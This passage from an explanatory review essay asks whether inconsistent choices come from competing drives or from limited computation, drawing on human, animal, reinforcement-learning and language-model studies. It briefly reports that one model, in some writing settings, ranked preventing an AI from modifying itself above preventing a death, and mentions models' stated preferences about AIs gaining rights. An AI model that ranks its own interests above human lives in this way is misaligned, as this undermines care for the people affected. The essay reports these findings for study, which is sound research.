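Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, repeated the survey with 206 people and added a follow-up question. In about three-quarters of the cases where people gave that explanation as their main one, they said the uncertain payment made it hard to know which choice was best. Enke and Graeber accept that doubt doesn't always indicate a mistake. They base their conclusion about delayed money on doubt together with inconsistent answers, the effect of harder arithmetic and the delay-free task.

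Like the boxes, the delay-free task has a weakness, because random answers could explain part of the result. Someone who picked a number at random from $0 to $50 would, on average, undervalue $50 that shrank once and overvalue $50 that shrank 84 times. But the cause would still be poor evaluation, not a second motive.

### Suspects and rectangles

Context effects allow a more direct test, because experimenters can give people a task with only one goal. Jennifer Trueblood (2012) asked participants which of three suspects was most likely to have committed a crime. For each suspect, participants saw two numbers showing the strength of two eyewitnesses' testimony. The first witness's testimony might be stronger against one suspect, and the second's against another. Adding a third suspect who resembled one of these two, but with slightly weaker testimony against him, made people more likely to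 accuse the one he resembled. Trueblood also found compromise and similarity effects.

Participants had no personal stake in either witness, so it is hard to see which drives could have conflicted. But the task had no exact rule for combining the two numbers, and participants might have changed their minds about which witness to trust.

Trueblood, Brown and colleagues (2013) removed that ambiguity by asking people which of three rectangles had the largest area. For example, a rectangle 50 pixels wide and 80 high has the same area as one 80 wide and 50 high. A third rectangle, 50 wide and 74 high, is clearly smaller than the tall one but harder to compare with the wide one. Adding a rectangle like this made them more likely to say the tall one was largest. The other two context effects also appeared.

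The result depends on the details of the display. Spektor, Kellen and Hotaling (2018) also used rectangles and found that adding a smaller rectangle could make people less likely to choose a similar larger one, as some decoys do with consumer products. The effects went in opposite directions, but in both studies an irrelevant shape changed how people judged size. Context effects can therefore occur without conflicting drives, although such drives could still add to the effect when someone is choosing a laptop.

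### What animals can add

Many of the nonhuman organisms in these experiments had more than one goal, so they may not offer simpler tests than people do. Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman (2011) studied a slime mould, a single-celled organism with no brain. It could choose between a moderately rich patch of food in the dark and a richer patch in the light, which harms it. When they added a poor patch in the dark, the slime mould became more likely to choose the better dark patch.

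The experiment shows that a decoy can affect the choices of an organism without a nervous system. It doesn't show that this can happen when the organism has only one goal, because the slime mould had to trade food against safety from light. The same problem affects an experiment by Shafir, Waite and Smith (2002), in which grey jays had to go further into a tube, where they couldn't easily watch for predators, to reach more raisins.

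Bateson, Healy and Hurly (2003) came closer to isolating a single goal. They offered hummingbirds artificial flowers that differed in the volume and concentration of their nectar, both of which affect how much energy a bird gets. Adding a third kind of flower changed the birds' preference between the other two.

But a difference in energy levels can itself cause the change in choices. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004) pointed out that animals learn about a decoy by consuming it, so birds trained with a decoy may be hungrier or fuller than birds trained without one. In their experiments with starlings, decoys affected choices when the birds' energy levels differed between conditions, but not when the levels were the same. A bird with one consistent goal may therefore choose differently because it needs food more in one condition.

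Parrish, Evans and Beran (2015) trained rhesus monkeys to pick the larger of two rectangles, and found that a third, smaller rectangle could influence which one they picked. This result separates limited computation from conflicting drives more clearly, because the monkeys received food only for a correct answer and so had no competing reason to choose the wrong shape.

Cohen, Teichman and colleagues (2019) changed the computation directly in *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. The worms usually chose consistently between odours, but a third odour could change their preference when the neurons that detected the odours responded asymmetrically. The researchers could make the worms inconsistent by altering genes that control the asymmetry between two of these neurons. A version of divisive normalisation accounted for the results. This is unusually good evidence that the way an animal processes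 information can cause inconsistency, although choosing between odours is very different from a human decision such as choosing a job.

### Emotion or effort in framing

De Martino, Kumaran and colleagues (2006) scanned 20 people's brains during a keep-or-lose task like the one Guo and colleagues later used under time pressure. The participants gambled 43 per cent of the time when the sure option was described as an amount to keep, and 62 per cent when it was described as an amount to lose.

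The amygdala, an area often linked to emotion, was more active when people made the choice that the wording favoured. People who were less affected by the wording had more activity in the orbital and medial prefrontal cortex. De Martino and colleagues concluded that an emotional response contributes to the framing effect, and that some people are better at taking account of it.

Most brain areas take part in many kinds of task, so activity in the amygdala doesn't prove that someone felt an emotion. To address this, Li, Smith and colleagues (2017) scanned 143 people in a similar task and compared the results with maps from more than 8,000 earlier imaging studies. People's brain activity looked most like that of people at rest when they went along with the wording, and most like that of people working on a task when they went against it. The match with emotion was weaker.

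Li and colleagues concluded that people follow the wording when they put little thought into the choice. That fits the eye-tracking evidence that people in a hurry often choose after looking at only one option. But brain activity that resembles rest shows only that people were less engaged, possibly because one option already felt right.

Talmi, Hurlemann and colleagues (2010) tested two people whose amygdalas had been destroyed by a rare genetic disease. Both still showed the framing effect, which is difficult to explain if the effect depends on the amygdala. But the disease develops slowly, so other parts of the brain may have taken over, and two patients are too few to settle the question. Evidence from brain scans somewhat favors low engagement and does not clearly support a conflict between an emotional system and a rational one.

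### When both causes may act

Conflicting drives and limited computation can both affect the same choice. Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin (1999) asked people to memorise a number and then choose between chocolate cake and fruit salad. When they could see the food, people remembering seven digits chose the cake more often than those remembering two. The longer number left them less capacity, but that alone doesn't explain why they favoured the cake. The most natural explanation is that people wanted both the pleasure of the cake and the benefits of the fruit, and needed spare attention to act on their wish for the benefits.

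Inconsistency in repeated choices may also have more than one cause. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, gave people the same pairs of gambles several times and found that neither task difficulty nor mental load explained why they changed their answers. People changed their answers more often when prominent features of the gambles, such as the probabilities of the most extreme outcomes, favoured different options.

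This counts against the simplest view, that people change their answers only because they are overloaded. But two features of a gamble can conflict even when a person has only one drive. Someone who only wants money, for example, may find it hard to weigh a better chance of the top prize against a greater risk of the worst outcome. She may also switch deliberately because she has no clear preference and would like to try each gamble.

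The distinction also depends on what counts as a drive. A student in the rectangle experiment may want both to answer correctly and to go home. If we count the wish to save effort as a drive, almost every shortcut involves conflicting drives, and the two explanations no longer make different predictions. Payne, Bettman and Johnson avoided this by treating effort as a drawback of pursuing a goal. The distinction is harder to maintain when people are tired or bored, because avoiding effort may then matter more to them than the task.

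Varying hunger and the difficulty of the choice in the same experiment would help separate the causes. If hungry people favour the unhealthy snack just as strongly when the choice is easy, hunger is probably acting as a motive. If hunger matters only when the options are hard to compare, it may be making people think less carefully. If hunger does both, it should affect easy choices and have a larger effect on hard ones.

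## Inconsistent choices in artificial learners

Artificial agents offer a good test of whether people choose inconsistently because several drives compete inside them or because they can't evaluate their options precisely, since researchers can set both an agent's reward and its limits. An agent that learns to maximise a single reward should choose consistently if competing drives are the cause, but could be just as inconsistent as people if the cause is imprecise evaluation and the agent has similar limits. In the cleanest experiment, an agent with one reward showed all three context effects. Language models also choose inconsistently, but we can learn much less from them about the cause because so many things go into their training.

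### One reward and three gambles

In *Apparently Irrational Choice as Optimal Sequential Decision Making* (2021), Chen, Chang and Howes trained an agent by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually adjusts itself to earn more reward. They built on Howes and colleagues' model of noisy calculations and comparisons. The agent in that model received all its evidence without penalty, whereas this agent has to choose what to find out and give up some reward to do so.

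Each problem has three gambles. In training, each gamble's chance of winning is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and the prizes follow a bell curve centered on 19.6. The agent can't observe these numbers directly. It has 12 possible actions.

| Action | Versions | What the agent finds out | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate a gamble's expected value | 3 | The value plus a random error | −0.1 |
| Compare two gambles' chances or prizes | 6 | Which is larger, or that they are equal (sometimes wrongly) | −0.01 |
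| Choose a gamble | 3 | – | 1 if it has the highest expected value, otherwise −1 |

An agent that makes three calculations and one comparison and then chooses correctly earns 1 − 0.31, or 0.69. A correct choice earns 2 more than a wrong one, so a calculation is worth making only if it raises the chance of choosing correctly by at least 5 percentage points, and a comparison only if it raises that chance by at least half a percentage point.

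Computer scientists call this a partially observable Markov decision process, because the agent must act on incomplete evidence about its situation. Nobody can compute the best policy exactly for a problem this complex, so Chen and colleagues approximated it with a neural network that receives the results of all the agent's actions so far and picks the next one. They trained the network on 3 million samples and repeated the training ten times from different random starting points.

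They then tested the agent on sets of gambles arranged to produce the attraction, compromise and similarity effects. The same learned policy produced all three.

The match with human choices is weaker evidence than it seems, because Chen and colleagues adjusted the noise and the costs until the pattern resembled the one in Trueblood's experiment with criminal suspects, and they used different settings to match Wedell's experiment with gambles. More importantly, at every noise level they tested, the agent earned more than an otherwise identical agent that could only calculate. The comparisons that helped it earn more also produced its context effects.

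The agent usually began by calculating the value of all three gambles. In random problems, it then chose more than half the time, but in attraction problems it nearly always looked for more evidence first. In 63 per cent of cases, it compared the decoy's prize with the prize of the gamble most likely to win, and it chose that gamble about three-quarters of the time.

People may not work in this order. Several psychologists argue that people mostly compare options and rarely calculate. An eye-tracking study by Noguchi and Stewart found that people look back and forth between options more than they study one at a time. The agent produces these effects while pursuing a single goal, but people may produce them in another way.

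### When more limits mean less inconsistency

Chen and colleagues also made each of the agent's limits more severe and measured the attraction effect.

| What gets worse | Attraction effect | How the agent adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations become noisier | Grows | It compares more and calculates less |
| Comparisons become noisier | Shrinks | It calculates more and compares less |
| Information costs more | Shrinks | It gathers less information |

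The size of the effect ranged from zero to more than 0.43, compared with 0.17 among Trueblood's participants and 0.14 among Wedell's.

The agent is most inconsistent when it calculates badly but can still compare gambles accurately and with little effort. Perfect calculations remove the effect, as in Howes and colleagues' model. If the agent's comparisons are worthless, it has to rely on its calculations, and calculating the decoy's value doesn't help it decide between the other two gambles. If gathering any information takes too much effort, the agent has to guess, and guessing doesn't favour the target either.

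A more limited agent can therefore be more coherent than a less limited one. An agent could also become less coherent as it improves, if it learned to compare well before it learned to multiply well. Chen and colleagues point out that decoys influence people less under time pressure, which fits the lower two rows of the table.

### Does one reward produce one goal?

An agent that learns from one reward may still end up with several goals. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner argued this in 2022 and called their idea shard theory. On their account, the reward strengthens whatever tendencies led to it, in the kinds of situation where the agent earned it, and the agent doesn't necessarily come to want the reward itself. The result may be a collection of "shards", each of which influences the agent's decisions only in some situations.

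Suppose a robot earns a reward for each parcel it delivers. It might learn to head for the lift when in the lobby and to avoid crowds when in a corridor. If a crowd is waiting for the lift, these tendencies conflict, and small details of the scene may determine which one prevails. The robot would seem to have competing drives, even though its designers rewarded only deliveries.

If training can create conflicting goals in this way, inconsistent choices by an agent with one reward don't prove that capacity limits are responsible. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, limits are still the better explanation. Howes and colleagues had found the same context effects when they estimated the best use of similar evidence by simulation, without training an agent on rewards. The attraction effect also weakened when the agent's calculations were more accurate, as it should if the agent uses comparisons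 to make up for poor calculations. For most artificial agents, including language models, nobody has worked out the best policy, so we can't check whether it would produce the same inconsistencies.

### Adding an option to a language model's menu

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. Developers usually train it first on a vast amount of human writing, a stage called pretraining. They then train it on examples of good answers, and often on people's ratings of its answers. A finished model has therefore learned from several objectives in turn.

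In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) ran a test that resembles a decoy experiment. They asked 12 models to choose between investments, each described by its expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk). The models had to answer with a single letter.

A language model scores each possible answer and then picks one using the same formula as Steverson and colleagues' imprecise chooser, with a setting called "temperature" in place of the effort of being precise. A higher temperature makes its answers more random. The model computes its scores from the whole question, so adding a third investment can change the scores of the other two and therefore their relative chances of being picked. If those scores stayed the same, their relative chances would too.

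Buchanan and Foster found that adding an investment that was worse in every respect could change how strongly a model preferred one of the other two. Suppose the first investment scores 2 points more than the second, and the temperature is 1. With only those two available, the model will pick the first 88 per cent of the time. If adding the third investment reduces the gap to 1 point, the model will still favour the first, but it will pick it in only 73 per cent of the cases where it picks one of the original two. The order of the two would change only if the original gap were small.

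This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, though it would count as an attraction effect only if the new investment consistently increased preference for whichever option dominated it. The models were otherwise very consistent. They hardly ever preferred a dominated investment, and their rankings were almost perfectly transitive. The models had to answer immediately, so these results may not hold when they can reason first.

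### Hints about what the user wants

Most studies of "context" in language models keep the options the same and change the information around them. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave 12 models about 140,000 choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. Before each choice, the model read a hint suggesting that the purchase was either for pleasure, such as considering an upgrade, or for a practical purpose, such as replacing something without overpaying.

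On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the expensive product after a hint about pleasure. The hints mattered most when the two products had similar scores without any hint. Larger models were not reliably less sensitive to the hints. In one family, the two largest models responded less than the two smallest, but in another, the largest responded about three times as strongly as the smallest. Sun and colleagues also had four of the models write out their reasoning before answering. This didn't weaken the effect, and it made the effect significantly stronger in two of them.

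Sun and colleagues contrast these results with theories that attribute human biases to limited thinking. If those theories applied here, more capable models should be less sensitive. But Chen and colleagues' agent shows that greater capacity doesn't always make choices more consistent. The models also probably weren't making mistakes. If a shopper wants to replace something without overpaying, a good assistant should lean towards the cheaper product.

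The results for different hints partly support this reading. Telling a model that the purchase was a treat increased its choices of the expensive product by 248 per cent, compared with telling it that the purchase was ordinary. Paying with a gift card instead of a bank account increased them by only 36 per cent. The buyer could keep any unspent money either way, so the method of payment gave little evidence of what she wanted. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models may be inferring users' preferences, which might explain why the most advanced models in their sample were the most sensitive.

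In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), Reusens, Goethals and colleagues found similar changes when models chose hotel rooms for a user. The models would pay more for features such as a harbour view if the user was on an all-expenses-paid business trip, and less if the user was a student on a tight budget. The user's past choices also affected the models' choices. Such changes can be coherent, because the model is choosing for different people.

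### The same choice in a news article and a Reddit post

The setting in which a model makes a choice can influence that choice even when the question doesn't mention the user's wishes. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models. The models made each choice as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or without a writing task.

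In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on questions such as which has the more interesting culture. For one model, changing the setting made a statistically significant difference in 37 per cent of tests, compared with 10 per cent for rewording the question and 5 per cent for changing the temperature.

In another experiment, the models chose between pairs drawn from 50 outcomes, such as preventing a death, receiving $1 million or saving 100 elephants. The broad order hardly changed between settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. But 61 per cent of outcomes had a significantly different rank in at least one pair of settings.

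The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another changed more. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate in any setting was 2.47 times the lowest. This figure probably overstates the instability, because the highest and lowest of five imprecise estimates will differ even when the underlying rate is constant. Between two settings, the rate differed by a factor of 1.55 on average.

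Some of the changes concerned serious questions. For six of seven world regions, one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other settings.

Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the model's preferences changed or only its estimate of what the user expected. A person may also express different opinions in an essay for a teacher and a post on Reddit without changing her mind. The study shows that a model's answers in one setting are a poor guide to its answers in another, but it doesn't identify competing goals or a lack of capacity as the cause.

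### A framing effect with other voters

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested whether wording changed the choices of 82 models. The prompt described a vote in which anyone who chose option A would survive, while those who chose B would die unless enough other people chose it. One version stressed that A was safe, and the other said that everyone would survive if more than half chose B.

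The models chose B in 4.3 per cent of trials with the first wording and 68.8 per cent with the second. The difference ranged across model families from 10 percentage points for DeepSeek's models to 100 for Mistral's, which went from never choosing B to always choosing it.

The two versions describe nearly the same rules, but the wording can affect what a voter should expect others to do. A voter who expects 30 per cent of people to choose B should expect to die if she joins them. If she expects 70 per cent to choose it, she can join them safely and might help to save them if the vote is close. If the second wording makes other people more likely to choose B, she has a good reason to respond to it. The disease problem tests description invariance more cleanly because its outcome doesn't depend on what anyone else chooses.

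### Do larger models become more coherent?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, report that models' preferences become more coherent as the models grow. They asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. They checked how often preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced them in fewer than 1 per cent. A utility function also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones.

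These findings make it unlikely that the models' answers are arbitrary. But reliable violations of transitivity are also rare in people, even though decoys and wording influence their choices. Mazeika and colleagues' main test used pairs of outcomes, so it couldn't reveal a context effect.

Some models always picked the first of two outcomes, or always the second, regardless of their order. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and averaged the answers, which treats this inconsistency as indifference. They defend this by showing that a utility function then predicts the models' other choices better.

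Someone who is indifferent between two options can coherently pick whichever comes first, but a small improvement to one option should end the indifference. If a model picks whichever option comes first when choosing between a parrot and $50, researchers could raise the sum to $60. If the model still picks by position, it was probably not indifferent. It may instead be unable to compare the two outcomes, or be using position as a shortcut.

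Mazeika and colleagues also found that two models ranked outcomes in much the same order when the language, phrasing and answer labels were changed. Their results are compatible with those of Trhlik and colleagues, because a model can be coherent within each setting but use different exchange rates from one to another. This resembles the coherent arbitrariness that Ariely and colleagues found in the prices students gave.

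In one respect, larger models were less coherent. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various sums later. The larger the model, the better hyperbolic discounting described its choices, and an agent that discounts hyperbolically can make plans that it later abandons. An appetite for immediate cash can't explain this trend, because language models have none, and poor arithmetic probably doesn't, because larger models should be better at it. Larger models may be better at reproducing how people answer such questions, although this experiment doesn't test that explanation.

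### A different meaning of "incoherent"

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, also report that larger models are sometimes more incoherent, but they use the word in a different sense. They give a model the same task many times and divide its error into two parts. Bias is how far its average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. They define incoherence as

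variance / (bias² + variance),

which is the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose a small model has a bias of 3 and a variance of 1. Its total error, bias squared plus variance, is 10, and its incoherence, the share of that error due to variance, is 10 per cent. A larger model with a bias of 0.5 and a variance of 0.75 has a total error of 1 and an incoherence of 75 per cent. The larger model is more accurate and its answers vary less, yet it is more incoherent by this measure. A model that always chose A over B, B over C and C over A would have no variance, and so no incoherence by this measure, even though no ranking fits its choices.

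Hägele and colleagues found that the share of error due to variance rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. As models got larger, this share fell on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest ones. These results concern random error and don't show whether a model's choices could come from a stable ranking of the options.

One experiment by Hägele and colleagues comes closer to testing a single-objective learner. They trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. The networks learned from numbers rather than human writing, and the program had only one goal. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so a larger share of the remaining error was random. The researchers infer that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over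 many steps. Learning from a program with one goal therefore didn't prevent erratic behaviour, but the experiment didn't test for context effects or preference reversals.

### Five possible causes

An inconsistent language model could have any of at least five causes, and each suggests a different way to make it more consistent.

| Possible cause | What should make the model more consistent |
|---|---|
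| Capacity limits | More accurate evaluation of the options |
| Imitation of human text | Training without examples of inconsistent human choices |
| Training stages with different objectives | Using the same objective at every stage |
| Several learned goals | A task in which only one of the goals matters |
| Useful information in the context | Stating exactly what the user wants |

Comparing small models with large ones can't separate these causes. A larger model may calculate more accurately, which should reduce errors, but it may also imitate people more closely and make better guesses about what a user wants. If sensitivity to context doesn't change as models grow, better calculation may be offsetting better imitation, or neither may matter.

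Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining and finetuning more directly. They finetuned two pretrained models, training each separately on its own set of example instructions and answers and on the set made for the other model. They repeated the training from three random starting points and measured 32 biases, including the framing effect. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models finetuned on the same instructions.

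This suggests that later training isn't the main source of the biases. It is also consistent with imitation, because models read most of their human text during pretraining. But the two models differed in size and design, so their capacity limits may have differed too. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in another pair of models of about equal size, which makes size alone a less likely explanation. To show that human text causes the biases, researchers would have to change the text and keep the network the same, which Itzhak and colleagues considered too expensive.

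The evidence that models learn several goals is weaker. In *Alignment Revisited* (2025), Gu, Wang and Han asked models about general principles and then tested whether they followed those principles in specific choices. The models often didn't, and small changes to a scenario could reverse their choices. Gu and colleagues suggest that each scenario activates one of several competing principles, much as shard theory would predict.

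However, some of their paired questions don't test the same principle. One asks whether people care more about looks than money in a partner, and the follow-up asks the model to choose a partner for itself. A model could believe that most people care more about looks and still prefer the richer partner. Another asks whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then whether a self-driving car should hit two people to avoid hitting five. Someone who consistently believes that deliberately killing one person is as bad as letting three die could answer yes to the first and no to the second.

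When a language model's answer changes with the wording of a question, the model may be reproducing a human framing effect from its training text. If so, the change isn't independent evidence about what causes the effect in humans. Language models are therefore weak evidence that capacity limits cause inconsistent choices, and equally weak evidence that conflicting drives do.

### A more decisive experiment

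A better experiment would use agents that had never learned from human text. Researchers could train them from scratch on random choices, with the payoff as the only reward, and vary noise, memory and computing time across agents. They could train a second group with much greater capacity but two conflicting rewards, such as payoff in some situations and safety in others.

All the agents would then choose between two gambles with and without a decoy, set a price for each gamble, and choose again after reading a different description of the same gambles. If capacity limits cause inconsistency, the first group should become consistent as their calculations become exact. If conflicting drives cause it, the second group should remain inconsistent even when their calculations are exact. If the first group also remained inconsistent, training might have given them several goals, as shard theory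 suggests, or they might not have finished learning.

The researchers could also train some agents in settings where decoys carry no information, like the box the shopkeeper made by copying A and removing 10 cents. Agents that use comparisons sensibly should learn to ignore such decoys, whereas agents with a fixed habit of choosing whatever beats another option would not.

A less expensive version could use an existing language model. Buchanan and Foster trained one to follow preset attitudes to risk, and its choices matched those attitudes closely. Researchers could similarly train a model to maximise expected payoff, tell it that the user wants nothing else, and add decoys. If the decoys still influenced its choices, but less when it had time to calculate, capacity limits would be a likely cause. The model would still have learned from human text, so the experiment with agents trained from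 scratch would provide stronger evidence.
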